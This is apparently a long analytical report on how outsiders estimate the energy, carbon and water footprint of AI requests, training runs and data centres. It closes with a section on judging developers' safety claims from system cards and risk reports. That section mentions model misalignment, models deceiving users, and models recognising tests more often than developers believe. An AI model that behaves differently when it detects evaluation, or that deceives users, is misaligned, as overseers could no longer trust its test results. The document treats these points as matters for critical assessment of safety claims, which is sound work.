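| AI Energy Score | Measured, one request at a time | 1.72 |
| Jegham and colleagues | Inferred from the speed of a commercial host | 1.10 |
| Pachot and Petit | Scaled from Google's figure | 0.10 |
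| Oviedo and colleagues | Calculated from the speed of a full server | 0.09 |
| ML.ENERGY 3.0 | Measured, many requests at a time | 0.04 |

The estimates differ in answer length, arithmetic precision and measurement boundaries, and correcting for these differences would narrow the 43-fold range. Most of the range would remain, because the two high figures assume that a server handles one or eight requests at a time. The three low figures are within a factor of 2.6 of one another. For this model, an assessor would learn more from the batch size than from any further detail about the model.

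The EcoLogits calculator came within about 10% of metered energy at the median when it had the right parameter counts, but it also gives high figures in some cases. Google's researchers quote EcoLogits estimates of 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a reply of only 50 tokens, without naming the model.

### What Google measured

Google published its study in August 2025. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded power at the power supplies of the machines that run the Gemini app. They included the small models that sort and route prompts. They then divided the energy by the number of prompts. For May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, made up of:

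- 0.14 Wh for the AI chips
- 0.06 Wh for the ordinary processors and memory that serve them
- 0.02 Wh for spare machines that stand idle in case of a surge or a failure
- 0.02 Wh for cooling and other data-centre overhead.

Elsworth and colleagues also gave a narrower estimate of 0.10 Wh to show what a typical benchmark would miss. This estimate counts only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Leaving out the other equipment lowers the total from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and counting only the most efficient sites lowers it further to 0.10 Wh.

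Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt in that order, and reported that model's average, 0.24 Wh. The figure is therefore not a median in the usual sense. Suppose that 60% of prompts went to a small model averaging 0.24 Wh and 40% to a large one averaging 3 Wh. Google's method would give 0.24 Wh, but the mean would be 1.34 Wh. These numbers are invented, and the real gap could be much smaller or larger.

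Google avoids the mean because a few prompts with very long texts, or on little-used models, use a disproportionate amount of energy and make the mean fluctuate. That is reasonable if the aim is to tell an ordinary user how much energy an ordinary prompt uses, but estimating a total requires the mean, and Google could have published both. Oviedo and colleagues' simulation suggests how much this matters even without reasoning models. Their median was 0.31 Wh, but their total for a billion requests works out at 0.73 Wh each. Part of the increase is an allowance for spare capacity and networks, but without it the mean is still about 0.56 Wh.

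Google left out much else:

- **Images and video.** The figure covers text prompts only. Willison quotes 2,282 joules (0.63 Wh) for an image from the model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A five-second video from another open model took 700 times the energy of a high-quality image, which means hundreds of watt-hours.
- **Volume.** Google counted its prompts to do the calculation but did not publish the count.
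- **Training.** Elsworth and colleagues left this to future work.
- **Networks and users' devices.** They excluded the networks outside Google's data centres, and phones and laptops, because Google does not control them.

They also did not say which model served the median prompt, on what hardware, or how long the prompts and answers were, so the result is difficult to apply to other services. Pachot and Petit had to assume the model behind the 0.24 Wh figure has 180 billion active parameters. If it has a third as many, all their estimates for other models nearly triple. The figure is a provider's claim, although Pachot and Petit say their method starts from "an observed literature anchor rather than from provider claims".

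### The dispute over carbon

Google estimated the emissions of the median prompt at 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, including 0.01 grams from making the hardware. The rest depends on how Google accounts for its electricity.

Market-based accounting credits a company for the clean power it buys, and it gave Google a factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour for 2024. Location-based accounting ignores those purchases and uses the average emissions of the grids where the data centres are, which gives 345 grams. With that factor, the same prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much.

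The market-based method follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for company reporting, and rewards companies for paying for clean electricity. The objection is that a data centre draws its power from the local grid whatever its owner has bought elsewhere. If a wind farm would have been built anyway, buying its output does not reduce emissions. The choice of method also affects the reported trend. Google reported that electricity emissions per prompt fell 47-fold in a year. With location-based factors, the fall would still be about 35-fold, because nearly all of it came from using less energy.

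Elsworth and colleagues printed both factors, so readers who prefer the location-based method can do the calculation themselves. This short piece of documentation lets readers dispute an accounting assumption that would otherwise have been hidden. The climate analyst Ketan Joshi is more critical in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, where he describes such releases as "curated nuggets of information". Even if the study's statistic is right, that description is reasonable because the study gives one favourable statistic and no total.

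Comparisons between companies can be meaningless when each counts different things. As Willison notes, Mistral reported 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token reply from its assistant, almost 40 times Google's figure. Mistral's headline results cover emissions, water and resource depletion, but not energy, so an outsider can't tell how much of the difference comes from less efficient computing and how much from the accounting.

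### Which estimates came close

In June 2025, Altman wrote in a parenthesis in a post on his personal blog that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the figure as "a real number" that might end the overestimates, but also described what was missing. Oviedo and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had measured or estimated it.

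Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh, published four months before Altman's figure, was about 12% lower. Jegham and colleagues' estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o request, published in May 2025, was 24% higher. Both groups published before Altman did, so they could not have adjusted their assumptions to match his figure. Oviedo and colleagues' estimate of 0.31 Wh is just as close, but they already knew of both disclosures, so the agreement is weaker evidence.

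Google's figure of 0.24 Wh also fits Epoch AI's view in February 2025 that the other main chatbots probably used about as much energy per request as GPT-4o or its smaller version.

Some of this success may be luck. Epoch AI deliberately chose high values. It assumed that GPT-4o had 400 billion parameters, the top of its range, with a quarter of them active, and that answers were 500 tokens long, although a large set of real chats averaged about 270. With its central guess of 200 billion parameters and 270-token answers, the same calculation gives about 0.08 Wh, a quarter of Altman's figure. Altman's average presumably includes some long requests and reasoning models, which Epoch AI's estimate for a typical GPT-4o query leaves out. Its high assumptions may have happened to offset these omissions.

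Jegham and colleagues' method did worse on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that people could measure directly. It estimated 1.99 Wh for a short request, while the ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 0.21 Wh for the chips alone. The commercial host may have been less efficient than the benchmark's setup, but the ninefold gap means the close match for GPT-4o is only weak evidence that the method is accurate.

The economist Alex de Vries's 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh per request was far too high, mainly because of the assumed length of a request, according to Epoch AI. De Vries had used a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. He also assumed older chips running at full power. Assessors did not need OpenAI's help to see that 2,000 tokens was far too long for a typical answer, because researchers had published large collections of chatbot conversations.

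The lack of documentation did not prevent good estimates for a short text request in 2025. This counts against the claim that scarce documentation hampers assessment, at least for the question most people ask. But in the spring of 2025, anyone who read estimates of both 0.3 and 3 Wh had to follow a technical argument to choose between them. The disclosures settled the matter for people who had not followed that argument, to the extent that people trust them.

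The success also holds only for a particular time. Google said that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies a starting figure of about 8 Wh. An outsider who estimated 0.3 Wh for Gemini in May 2024 would have been 26 times too low, and even the notorious 3 Wh estimate would have been too low. Google attributed a 23-fold reduction to better models, but its method measures whichever model serves the median prompt, so moving most users to a smaller model could produce much of such a fall at once. Google did not publish the 2024 figure at the time, so nobody outside the company could have corrected the mistake.

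### The claim that a request uses ten times as much as a web search

The popular comparison with a web search is tied to the same 3 Wh estimate, which Luccioni and colleagues traced to the remark by Alphabet's chairman and Google's 2009 figure for the energy used by a search. The chairman was referring to the financial cost of an exchange, which de Vries converted into an energy estimate.

Epoch AI traces de Vries's number to SemiAnalysis's calculation instead. The two accounts are compatible, since a rough comparison of costs and a calculation based on overlong answers can both give about 3 Wh. Both estimates are weak, but readers could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

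Journalists then repeated the result without explaining where it came from. In Luccioni and colleagues' sample of 100 news articles, 75 gave an energy figure for a ChatGPT request without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source. Only 5 called for caution or more transparency.

Oviedo and colleagues know of no public figure for the energy of a web search newer than the 0.3 Wh from 2009, which they think is probably too high for a search today. It would therefore be another mistake to divide Altman's 0.34 Wh by that figure and conclude that a chatbot request now uses about the same energy as a search. Only the companies that run search engines can supply a current ratio.

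### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, most of which users may never see. Oviedo and colleagues simulated requests with a median output of 5,000 tokens and found a median energy use of 3.9 Wh per request, about 13 times their figure for an ordinary request. Half of the results fell between 2.2 and 7.1 Wh. If a tenth of all requests were of this kind, total energy use would more than double.

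Jegham and colleagues give higher estimates of 7 Wh for a short request to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 39 Wh (standard deviation 20 Wh) for a long one, and 24 to 34 Wh for DeepSeek-R1. Others can partly check the R1 estimate because the model is open-weight. ML.ENERGY measured a median of 7.5 Wh for R1 requests that averaged about 11,300 tokens, on chips newer than the H100. Oviedo and colleagues convert this to about 21 Wh on an H100. The choice of chip alone can therefore change the result almost threefold, and only OpenAI and its cloud providers know which chips o3 used.

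For later models, Pachot and Petit (2026) estimate 2.8 Wh for GPT-5.2, 3.0 Wh for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.17 Wh for GPT-5 mini. These estimates are for a standard request with about 550 tokens of output, so they don't cover long reasoning. They also depend heavily on assumed model sizes. Working the formula backwards gives about 75 billion active parameters for Llama 3.1 70B, which is close to its actual size, and about 2.4 trillion for GPT-5.2, whose parameter count OpenAI has not published.

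An agent is a model that carries out a task, such as fixing a program, in many steps, and it may start other agents to help. Users of coding agents have one of the missing inputs, because tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code log how many tokens each session used. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, multiplied the token counts in his own logs by energy figures per token derived from Epoch AI's work. He expected a session to use orders of magnitude more energy than the median chatbot query, because a session involves hundreds of requests, most of them longer than that query.

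The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a similar estimate in 2026, in an article that Skeptical Science reprinted as *The real energy use of agentic AI*. He thought the reassuring figures for individual prompts were hard to reconcile with the growth of data centres. According to Fast Company Middle East, his median prompt to an agent used about 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query. The magazine gives this as 150 kilowatt-hours, but 600 times the 0.24 Wh of a chatbot query is about 150 watt-hours, so the unit must be a mistake.

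The data scientist Hadley Wickham (2026), in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, estimated the energy per million tokens for an open-weight model, Kimi K3. He assumed that it runs on a server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips that draws 12.7 kW before cooling. To extend the estimate to the closed models he also uses, he assumed that energy rises in line with price. This method is convenient because prices are public, but it makes developers with higher profit margins look less efficient than they are.

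All three are heavy users, so their logs aren't evidence about the average customer. Their token counts should be accurate, however, so the main uncertainty is energy per token, especially for input. An agent may send its whole working history back to the model at every step, and the server can either process it all again or reuse stored results (caching). Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, each with the same 100,000 tokens of input. Using Epoch AI's figure of almost 40 Wh for reading that much text, processing it afresh each time would take about 4,000 Wh. With perfect caching, the server would read it only once, using about 40 Wh. Logs can record how many tokens came from the cache, but not how much energy the developer used to store and retrieve them.

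Neither disclosure can show which of these estimates is right. Google's median doesn't reflect how much energy its most energy-intensive models use, as long as they serve a minority of prompts, and Altman gave one overall average. Ostrovsky reports that more than 90% of Americans who use AI use free chatbots, so the low estimates are probably about right for most individuals. They are much less useful for estimating total energy use. If one request in 600 were an agent task like Hausfather's, agents would use about as much energy as all ordinary chatbot queries.

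## Estimating total energy, water use and training costs

Calculating a total from a per-request figure requires the number of requests. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, a billion prompts a day would use about 88 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a billion watt-hours) a year, and ten billion would use about 880 GWh. Google has not published its number of prompts, so outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer.

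OpenAI has given a count for ChatGPT, 2.5 billion a day. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a report from the United Nations University, use the same number. Their total is 383 GWh a year, according to the press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026). They assumed 0.42 Wh per text prompt, as changingtimes notes in *UN University researchers urge action to combat the environmental impacts of AI*:

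2.5 billion × 0.42 Wh × 365 = 383 GWh.

That is about a quarter more than Altman's 0.34 Wh gives, so the choice between the two figures matters little. Assuming that every prompt is text could cause a much larger error. According to UNRIC, a chat query takes about 200 times as much energy as a simple task such as sorting an email, and a short video can take 200,000 times as much. Such a video therefore uses as much energy as about 1,000 chat queries, so the total would roughly double if one prompt in a thousand produced one.

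### Evidence that replaces request counts

Most products have no published count, so assessors use evidence about companies, chips and buildings.

| Evidence | What it shows | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Company sustainability reports | Electricity, water and emissions of the whole company | AI is mixed with other computing, and companies leave out different items |
| Chip shipments | The most power that AI chips could draw | Too high if chips are in storage or idle |
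| Grid and utility filings | Metered electricity, or the power requested for a planned site | Meters are accurate but rarely separate AI; requests are often too high because some sites never open |
| Building, air and water permits | The most that a site may build, emit or use | Usually above actual use, but too low if equipment runs without a permit |
| Satellite images | Buildings, generators and cooling equipment | Show capacity, but not whether the chips inside are busy |

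Much of this is evidence of capacity, and estimates based on it tend to be too high. Estimates based on permits can also be too low, because they leave out equipment that has no permit. According to the Bloomberg story *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026), some of the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centres near Memphis had no clean air permit in August 2026.

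Satellite images can help assessors estimate a data centre's power use because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Ostrovsky shows an image of a building at Meta's Prometheus site with that equipment outlined. By counting the units and looking up their cooling capacity, an assessor can estimate the most power the building could use. Operators install spare units, so this estimate is probably too high.

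To estimate energy use from chip shipments, assessors multiply the number of chips by the power each one needs. Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 W. It multiplies that by 2.03 for the other computing hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, which gives 1.7 kW. At three-quarters of that load, a million H100s running all year would use about 11 TWh. Replacing Epoch AI's combined factor of 2.44 with Google's measured ratio of 1.72 lowers the estimate to about 8 TWh. Someone who knew the exact number of chips could still be wrong by about a third, before allowing for idle ones.

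### Working one site to an annual figure

xAI brought a 140-megawatt (MW) data centre online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. A year has 8,760 hours, so the most electricity a site of that size can use is

140 MW × 8,760 hours = 1.23 TWh.

No site runs at full power all year. Epoch AI puts the average draw during training at around three-quarters of the peak, which would bring the site's annual use to 0.92 TWh. If the site averaged only half its rated power, it would use 0.61 TWh. An outsider who knows only the power rating can therefore estimate annual use to within a factor of about two, as long as the site is reasonably busy. That is much better than the estimates for a single request to a closed model, where a few plausible guesses produced a 64-fold range.

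The same site's emissions are fairly easy to estimate if it runs on gas. At Epoch AI's factor of 0.49 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, 0.92 TWh would produce about 450,000 tonnes a year. Water use is harder to estimate because sites differ a lot in how they cool their machines. Epoch AI uses an average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour at the data centre and about 0.6 litres for producing the power from gas, which would give 2.2 billion litres a year. Three-quarters of that total depends on an industry average. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* describes companies switching to cooling systems that use less water and more electricity.

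A site's total may include computing for more than one company. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, billions of dollars for computing at Colossus in Memphis. Joshi (2026), in *BRIEFING*, cites an analyst who used those payments to estimate that the site handles half of Anthropic's queries.

### Separating AI from other computing

The xAI site is devoted to AI, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon often run AI in the same buildings as email, video and other companies' websites. Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who is trying to estimate AI's emissions indirectly, says in Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) that hardly any technology company lists AI separately in its reports. LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) reports that the 400 largest US data centres emit more greenhouse gas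 in a year than Denmark, but that total includes emissions from work other than AI.

Outsiders can count only the sites built for AI, count the AI chips, or apply an assumed share to the total for all data centres. The results differ considerably:

- **Assumed share.** The UN University report puts all data centres at 448 TWh in 2025. Jamaica Gleaner's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives AI's share as about 20%, or 90 TWh.
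- **AI-focused sites.** The Our World in Data figure for the same year, 155 TWh, would make the share 35%.
- **Power capacity.** AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* quotes 29.6 gigawatts (GW) for AI from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Running all year at three-quarters load, that would use 194 TWh.

Some of the difference comes from timing, because capacity grew quickly during 2025 and a year-end figure overstates the year's average. The definition of AI also accounts for some of it, since a system that recommends videos is AI by most definitions, but many people who ask about "AI's energy use" mean chatbots. A developer could settle this for its own products by publishing how much electricity each one uses.

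### What the largest cloud companies report

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have about two-thirds of the data-centre power capacity in a ranking of 15 companies by the financial firm Jefferies, according to Axios, so their reports cover much of the industry. In July 2026 Axios published a comparison by Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who made the 2023 estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT request under the name de Vries. He ranked the four on transparency alone:

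| Company | Rank | Main strengths and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | The only one to report water used in generating its electricity |
| Google | 2 (tied) | Strong figures on energy efficiency; no company-wide figure for water efficiency |
| Microsoft | 2 (tied) | New figures for water and power at individual sites |
| Amazon | 4 | Fewest figures, and no total for electricity; the best reported water efficiency |

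Meta's first-place ranking was based on its previous year's report because its 2026 report had not come out. The most serious gap is Amazon's missing electricity total. Emissions from purchased power are calculated by multiplying electricity use by a carbon factor, so without that total, outsiders can't check whether Amazon's emissions figures are plausible. Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint.

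Google prefers not to give a global average for its water efficiency, arguing that one would hide how it manages local risks. De Vries-Gao calculated an average from Google's own data and estimated that Google would rank last of the four. This calculation was possible only because Google had published the underlying figures.

### What counts as water use

Most fuel-burning and nuclear power stations also use water. Axios reports de Vries-Gao's calculation that Meta's indirect water use through electricity was about 24 times the amount used at its data centres. If the other three companies are similar, their reports leave out almost all of their water use. De Vries-Gao says nobody knows whether they are, because they publish nothing comparable. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation, told Axios it was "probably not totally fair" to hold technology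 companies responsible for the water used by power stations, though he thought the question was legitimate.

Epoch AI's figures for the Memphis site imply that producing the electricity takes only a third as much water as the data centre itself uses, so Meta's ratio is about 70 times as high. Meta may use unusually little water for cooling, and its electricity comes from other sources, but differences in accounting probably also explain some of the gap.

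The UN University's total of 4.5 trillion litres for 2025 works out at about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, compared with Epoch AI's 0.6 litres for gas. The UN figure reflects a world mix of power sources, some of which need far more water than gas. UNRIC says switching from coal to bioenergy multiplies water use more than thirtyfold. Evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs can also add a lot if researchers attribute it to the electricity rather than to the reservoir's other uses.

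The press release says the water footprint of a kilowatt-hour includes cooling. But the Jamaica Gleaner says the study did not examine the water used to cool data centres, which is what most people mean when they ask how much water AI uses. A reader who compared the UN total with a company's on-site figure would be comparing amounts that overlap little, if at all.

Popular claims about single requests can be off by more than that. Marketplace reported in an October 2026 headline that a simple AI query uses a bottle of water for cooling. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 0.42 Wh query would use less than a millilitre. To use a half-litre bottle, a query would need about 280 Wh, which is closer to the energy used for a video or a long agent session.

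### OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

The big cloud companies publish some data, but Raimonde and Maxwell found that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic had published no emissions data by August 2026. SpaceX had revised its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, to list water scarcity as a business risk, but the filing did not address emissions.

Anthropic has since filed its own S-1, which indicates where its electricity will come from but not how much it uses now. According to Joshi, the filing lists gas prices and competition for gas among the company's risks and dismisses renewable power as too expensive. In November, he found that Anthropic had never disclosed any energy or emissions data. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) reports that the filing sets out a move from rented computing to the company's own dedicated data centres.

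Outsiders can use a company's generator purchases to estimate its emissions. Joshi reports that Anthropic agreed in November to buy 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, and estimates that they would emit about 6 million tonnes a year. Running at full power all year, they would produce 14.9 TWh and, by Epoch AI's factor for gas, emit 7.3 million tonnes. Joshi's figure is therefore equivalent to running them at full power about 80% of the time. If Anthropic kept half of them in reserve, emissions would be under 4 million tonnes. The purchase gives a reasonable upper limit on emissions, and knowing how Anthropic plans to use the generators would remove most of the remaining uncertainty.

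Large companies had to file emissions reports in California that same month, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's could leave out emissions from most of their computing. Companies report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1) and purchased energy (Scope 2) separately from those of their supply chain (Scope 3). Raimonde and Maxwell note that both developers rent data centres and might report the emissions under Scope 3. A court had halted enforcement of the Scope 3 requirement days before the story in Mirza (2026), *What's next for California's climate laws following an appeals court split decision*.

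### Estimating the energy of a training run

Training is in some ways easier to estimate than everyday use, because it is one job on one kind of chip. The energy used is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the average power per chip, including each chip's share of the power used by everything else in the building. If the developer has not published chip-hours, an assessor can work them out from the number of calculations. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations on H100 chips that achieve 40% of their peak speed takes about 70 million chip-hours. At 1.28 kW per chip, that is about 90 GWh. The same run would use 120 GWh at 30% of peak speed and 72 GWh at 50%.

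For xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, Epoch AI started from an estimate of 246 million H100-hours:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 315 GWh,

which it gives as 310 GWh. The last factor is the average load. Epoch AI also estimated 750 million litres of water, 154,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and a cost of $490 million.

The hardware factors could be wrong by tens of per cent. With Google's ratio for overhead, for example, the total would be about 220 GWh. The number of chip-hours is much less certain. Epoch AI scaled up what it knew about Grok 3 using xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and it has no independent check on the result. It calculated the cost in two ways, from the price of renting the chips and from the price of buying and powering them, and both gave $490 million. An error in the amount of computing would affect both calculations,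 so their agreement doesn't confirm that amount.

Electricity is a small part of that cost. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 310 GWh costs between $25 million and $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the total. A developer's training budget is therefore a poor guide to its energy use, because the budget mostly reflects the price of chips.

Stanford's estimate for the same model is 72,816 tonnes, according to AlgeriaTech, less than half of Epoch AI's. Leaving out the factor of 2.03 that Epoch AI applies for other hardware would produce almost exactly this gap, but that may be a coincidence, since the estimates could also differ on chip-hours or the carbon emitted per unit of electricity. xAI could show which estimate is closer by publishing its own figure.

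Comparisons with everyday life also cause confusion, because two correct comparisons can make the same amount of energy sound many times larger or smaller. Ostrovsky compares the energy used to train Grok 4 with a year's supply for a town of 4,000 Americans. He bases the town's supply on all the energy the country uses, including petrol and industry, divided by its population. If only household electricity is counted, at his figure of 29,000 Wh a day per home, the same 310 GWh would supply about 29,000 homes for a year.

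### What the few training disclosures add

Meta disclosed emissions of 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4, along with 7.38 million hours of chip time. At 700 W per chip, that is 5.2 GWh of energy, or 0.39 kg of emissions per kilowatt-hour. This is close to a typical figure for US grid electricity, so Meta seems to have counted only the chips' rated power. Applying Epoch AI's factors for other hardware, cooling and average load would bring the total to about 3,650 tonnes.

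Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training emissions is 77 times Meta's figure for Llama 4. Chip time accounts for a factor of 33, Epoch AI's wider measurement boundary for another 1.8, and dirtier electricity for about 1.3. Comparing the two tonnages alone would therefore overstate the difference in computing more than twofold. Outsiders can correct for this only because Meta also published its chip-hours.

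AI21 Labs stopped publishing such figures after 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether its training later became more efficient or simply larger.

None of these figures covers all the work of developing a model, which also includes experiments and models that developers abandon or never release. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs accounted for less than 25% of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same were true of xAI, the work behind Grok 4 would have used more than 1.2 TWh, although some of that work would also have served other models.

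This makes the UN University's account of OpenAI hard to accept. UNRIC attributes 80% to 90% of AI's energy use to inference. If ChatGPT's 383 GWh were that share of OpenAI's total, everything else OpenAI does would use between 43 and 96 GWh a year, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for the final run of Grok 4. OpenAI could be using much less energy than xAI for such work, but it's more likely that its inference uses far more than 383 GWh, that the 80% to 90% share is out of date for frontier developers, or both.

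### Why the 2026 totals disagree

The UN University puts the carbon total for all data centres' electricity in 2025 at 189 million tonnes, so a 20% share for AI would be about 38 million tonnes. Joshi reaches a much higher result, finding that AI may already emit more over its lifecycle than all international aviation. De Vries-Gao's study in the journal *Patterns* estimated up to 80 million tonnes for AI in 2025, which iAfrica describes as more than 8% of global aviation emissions. Aviation as a whole therefore emits a little under a billion tonnes. International flights account for more than half of that, so Joshi's result must be at least 13 times the UN University's implied figure for AI.

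Differences in fuel do not explain the discrepancy. The UN's totals imply 0.42 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Joshi finds that selected large US projects are buying 70% fossil power, 15% grid power and 15% renewable power. If the fossil part is all gas, that mix emits about 0.40 kg per kilowatt-hour.

The larger difference is that the UN report counts only the emissions from electricity, while Joshi counts lifecycle emissions, including those from making the chips and constructing the buildings. Kolasi also counts supply chains in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, and attributes up to 1.1% of the world's energy demand in 2026 to AI, compared with the 0.2% that he quotes from an analysis of electricity alone. But his definition of AI includes industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and some hospital software, so supply chains account for only part of the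 difference.

Timing and the definition of AI also affect the total. According to Ostrovsky, data centres' power needs roughly double every year, so a total for 2026 could be twice one for 2025. Using 35% instead of 20% for AI's share adds a factor of 1.7. Together these give a factor of about 3.5, and a lifecycle allowance of about four would explain the rest of the difference. Joshi may have reached his result differently, but this reconstruction shows that two totals can differ more than tenfold without either containing a mistake.

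De Vries-Gao's estimate lies between the two. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI boom has released same amount of CO2 in 2025*, he used technology companies' reporting and tried to measure AI specifically. His upper figure of 80 million tonnes of CO2 is twice what the UN's figures imply for AI, but his 765 billion litres of water is slightly below the 900 billion that a 20% share of the UN total would give. One estimate can be higher on carbon and lower on water because the two depend on different assumptions about where the electricity comes from.

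The forecasts differ even more in their assumptions. The UN report projects 945 TWh and 399 million tonnes for all data centres in 2030. That is again 0.42 kg per kilowatt-hour, so the report assumes that electricity becomes neither cleaner nor dirtier. Joshi extends current trends without new regulation and finds that growth in AI data centres would add more emissions in 2035 alone than electric cars are expected to save over the previous ten years. Published company records can correct the starting point of such forecasts, but not their assumptions about growth.

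### Which decisions the errors affect

Grid planners need to know how many megawatts a site will draw, where and from what date, and can largely ignore the dispute over what counts as AI. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, according to UNRIC, and the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028, a decision that did not require documents from AI developers.

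Planners' forecasts of electricity demand are less reliable than their meter readings. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale power prices in the US mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year earlier. Ostrovsky reports that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, but some observers blame flawed demand forecasts more than the demand itself. If they are right, households are paying for a forecasting error. Firm construction dates and contracts would reduce that error more than any system card would.

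Local permits depend on figures for the individual site. Google is at least right that a global average for water efficiency doesn't help a town in a drought. Councils can use site-level figures like those Microsoft now provides. Residents can also measure some effects themselves. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus after the turbines arrived. They didn't need xAI's records to detect the increase, but they could detect it only after people had been breathing the gas.

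Missing documentation affects climate accounts most, because they require AI's share of the electricity, the boundary of what is counted and the carbon intensity of the supply. *Officials hugely underestimated impact of AI datacentres on UK carbon emissions* (Gayle, 2026) reports that in May 2026 British officials raised their estimate of emissions from the country's AI data centres more than a hundredfold, to as much as 123 million tonnes over ten years. A government relying on the earlier figure could have left the industry out of its carbon budget. Rented computing creates a similar gap in company accounts. If Anthropic treats the power it uses in Memphis as part of its supply chain, and SpaceX publishes nothing about the gas it burns there, neither company's public accounts will include those emissions.

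## Judging safety claims from a developer's own documents

Outsiders can check claims about energy against chip shipments, permits or satellite images, but they have no comparable sources for checking a claim that a model is unlikely to deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. To judge such a claim, they usually start with the developer's own account, most often a system card, and try to find out how much evidence supports each statement.

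### How to read a system card

Six steps work for most safety claims:

1. Write down the claim in full, with the model version and any qualifying words. "We found no sign that the model can do this" is much weaker than "the model can't do this". The version matters because developers rarely update their documents after a major change to a model, as Mamirov and colleagues note.
2. Find the test behind the claim. If there isn't one, the claim is only the developer's opinion.
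3. Find out how hard the testers tried to draw out the behaviour, which specialists call elicitation. A model might fail a hacking task in a single attempt without tools, yet succeed once in fifty attempts with them.
4. Find the pass mark, and check whether the developer set it before seeing the results.
5. Find out who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether they were free to publish a bad result.
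6. List what the developer withheld and the reason it gave.

A test can also be too easy to show what a model cannot do. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

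Longer documents split a claim into parts, so the reader also has to check how the parts fit together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". The four claims that support it are all weaker, as two use "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely".

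That can be reasonable, because several independent pieces of evidence can justify a firmer conclusion than any one of them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the chance of misalignment starts at 1 in 2 and each piece of evidence alone would lower it to 1 in 5. Four independent pieces would lower the chance to 1 in 257, but if all four rest on the same assumption, it could stay at 1 in 5. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could weaken several of the supporting claims at once.

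### One claim worked through

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development (R&D) in any field. In a risk report, a developer covers several models and argues for an overall conclusion, but the steps for judging it are the same as for a system card. This claim is a useful example because METR (2026) reviewed it with access to non-public material and published its review in May.

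| Step | What METR's review shows |
|---|---|
| Claim | Catastrophic risk from automated R&D is very low |
| Test | Includes a survey of how people inside Anthropic use the model |
| Effort | Too few people, answer options that were too coarse, and questionable framing |
| Pass mark | Full automation, which ignores a large speed-up short of that |
| Tester | Anthropic |
| Withheld | Some material that METR saw |

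METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It later agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A careful reader in February would have correctly concluded that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low, though the weak report did not show that the model was dangerous either.

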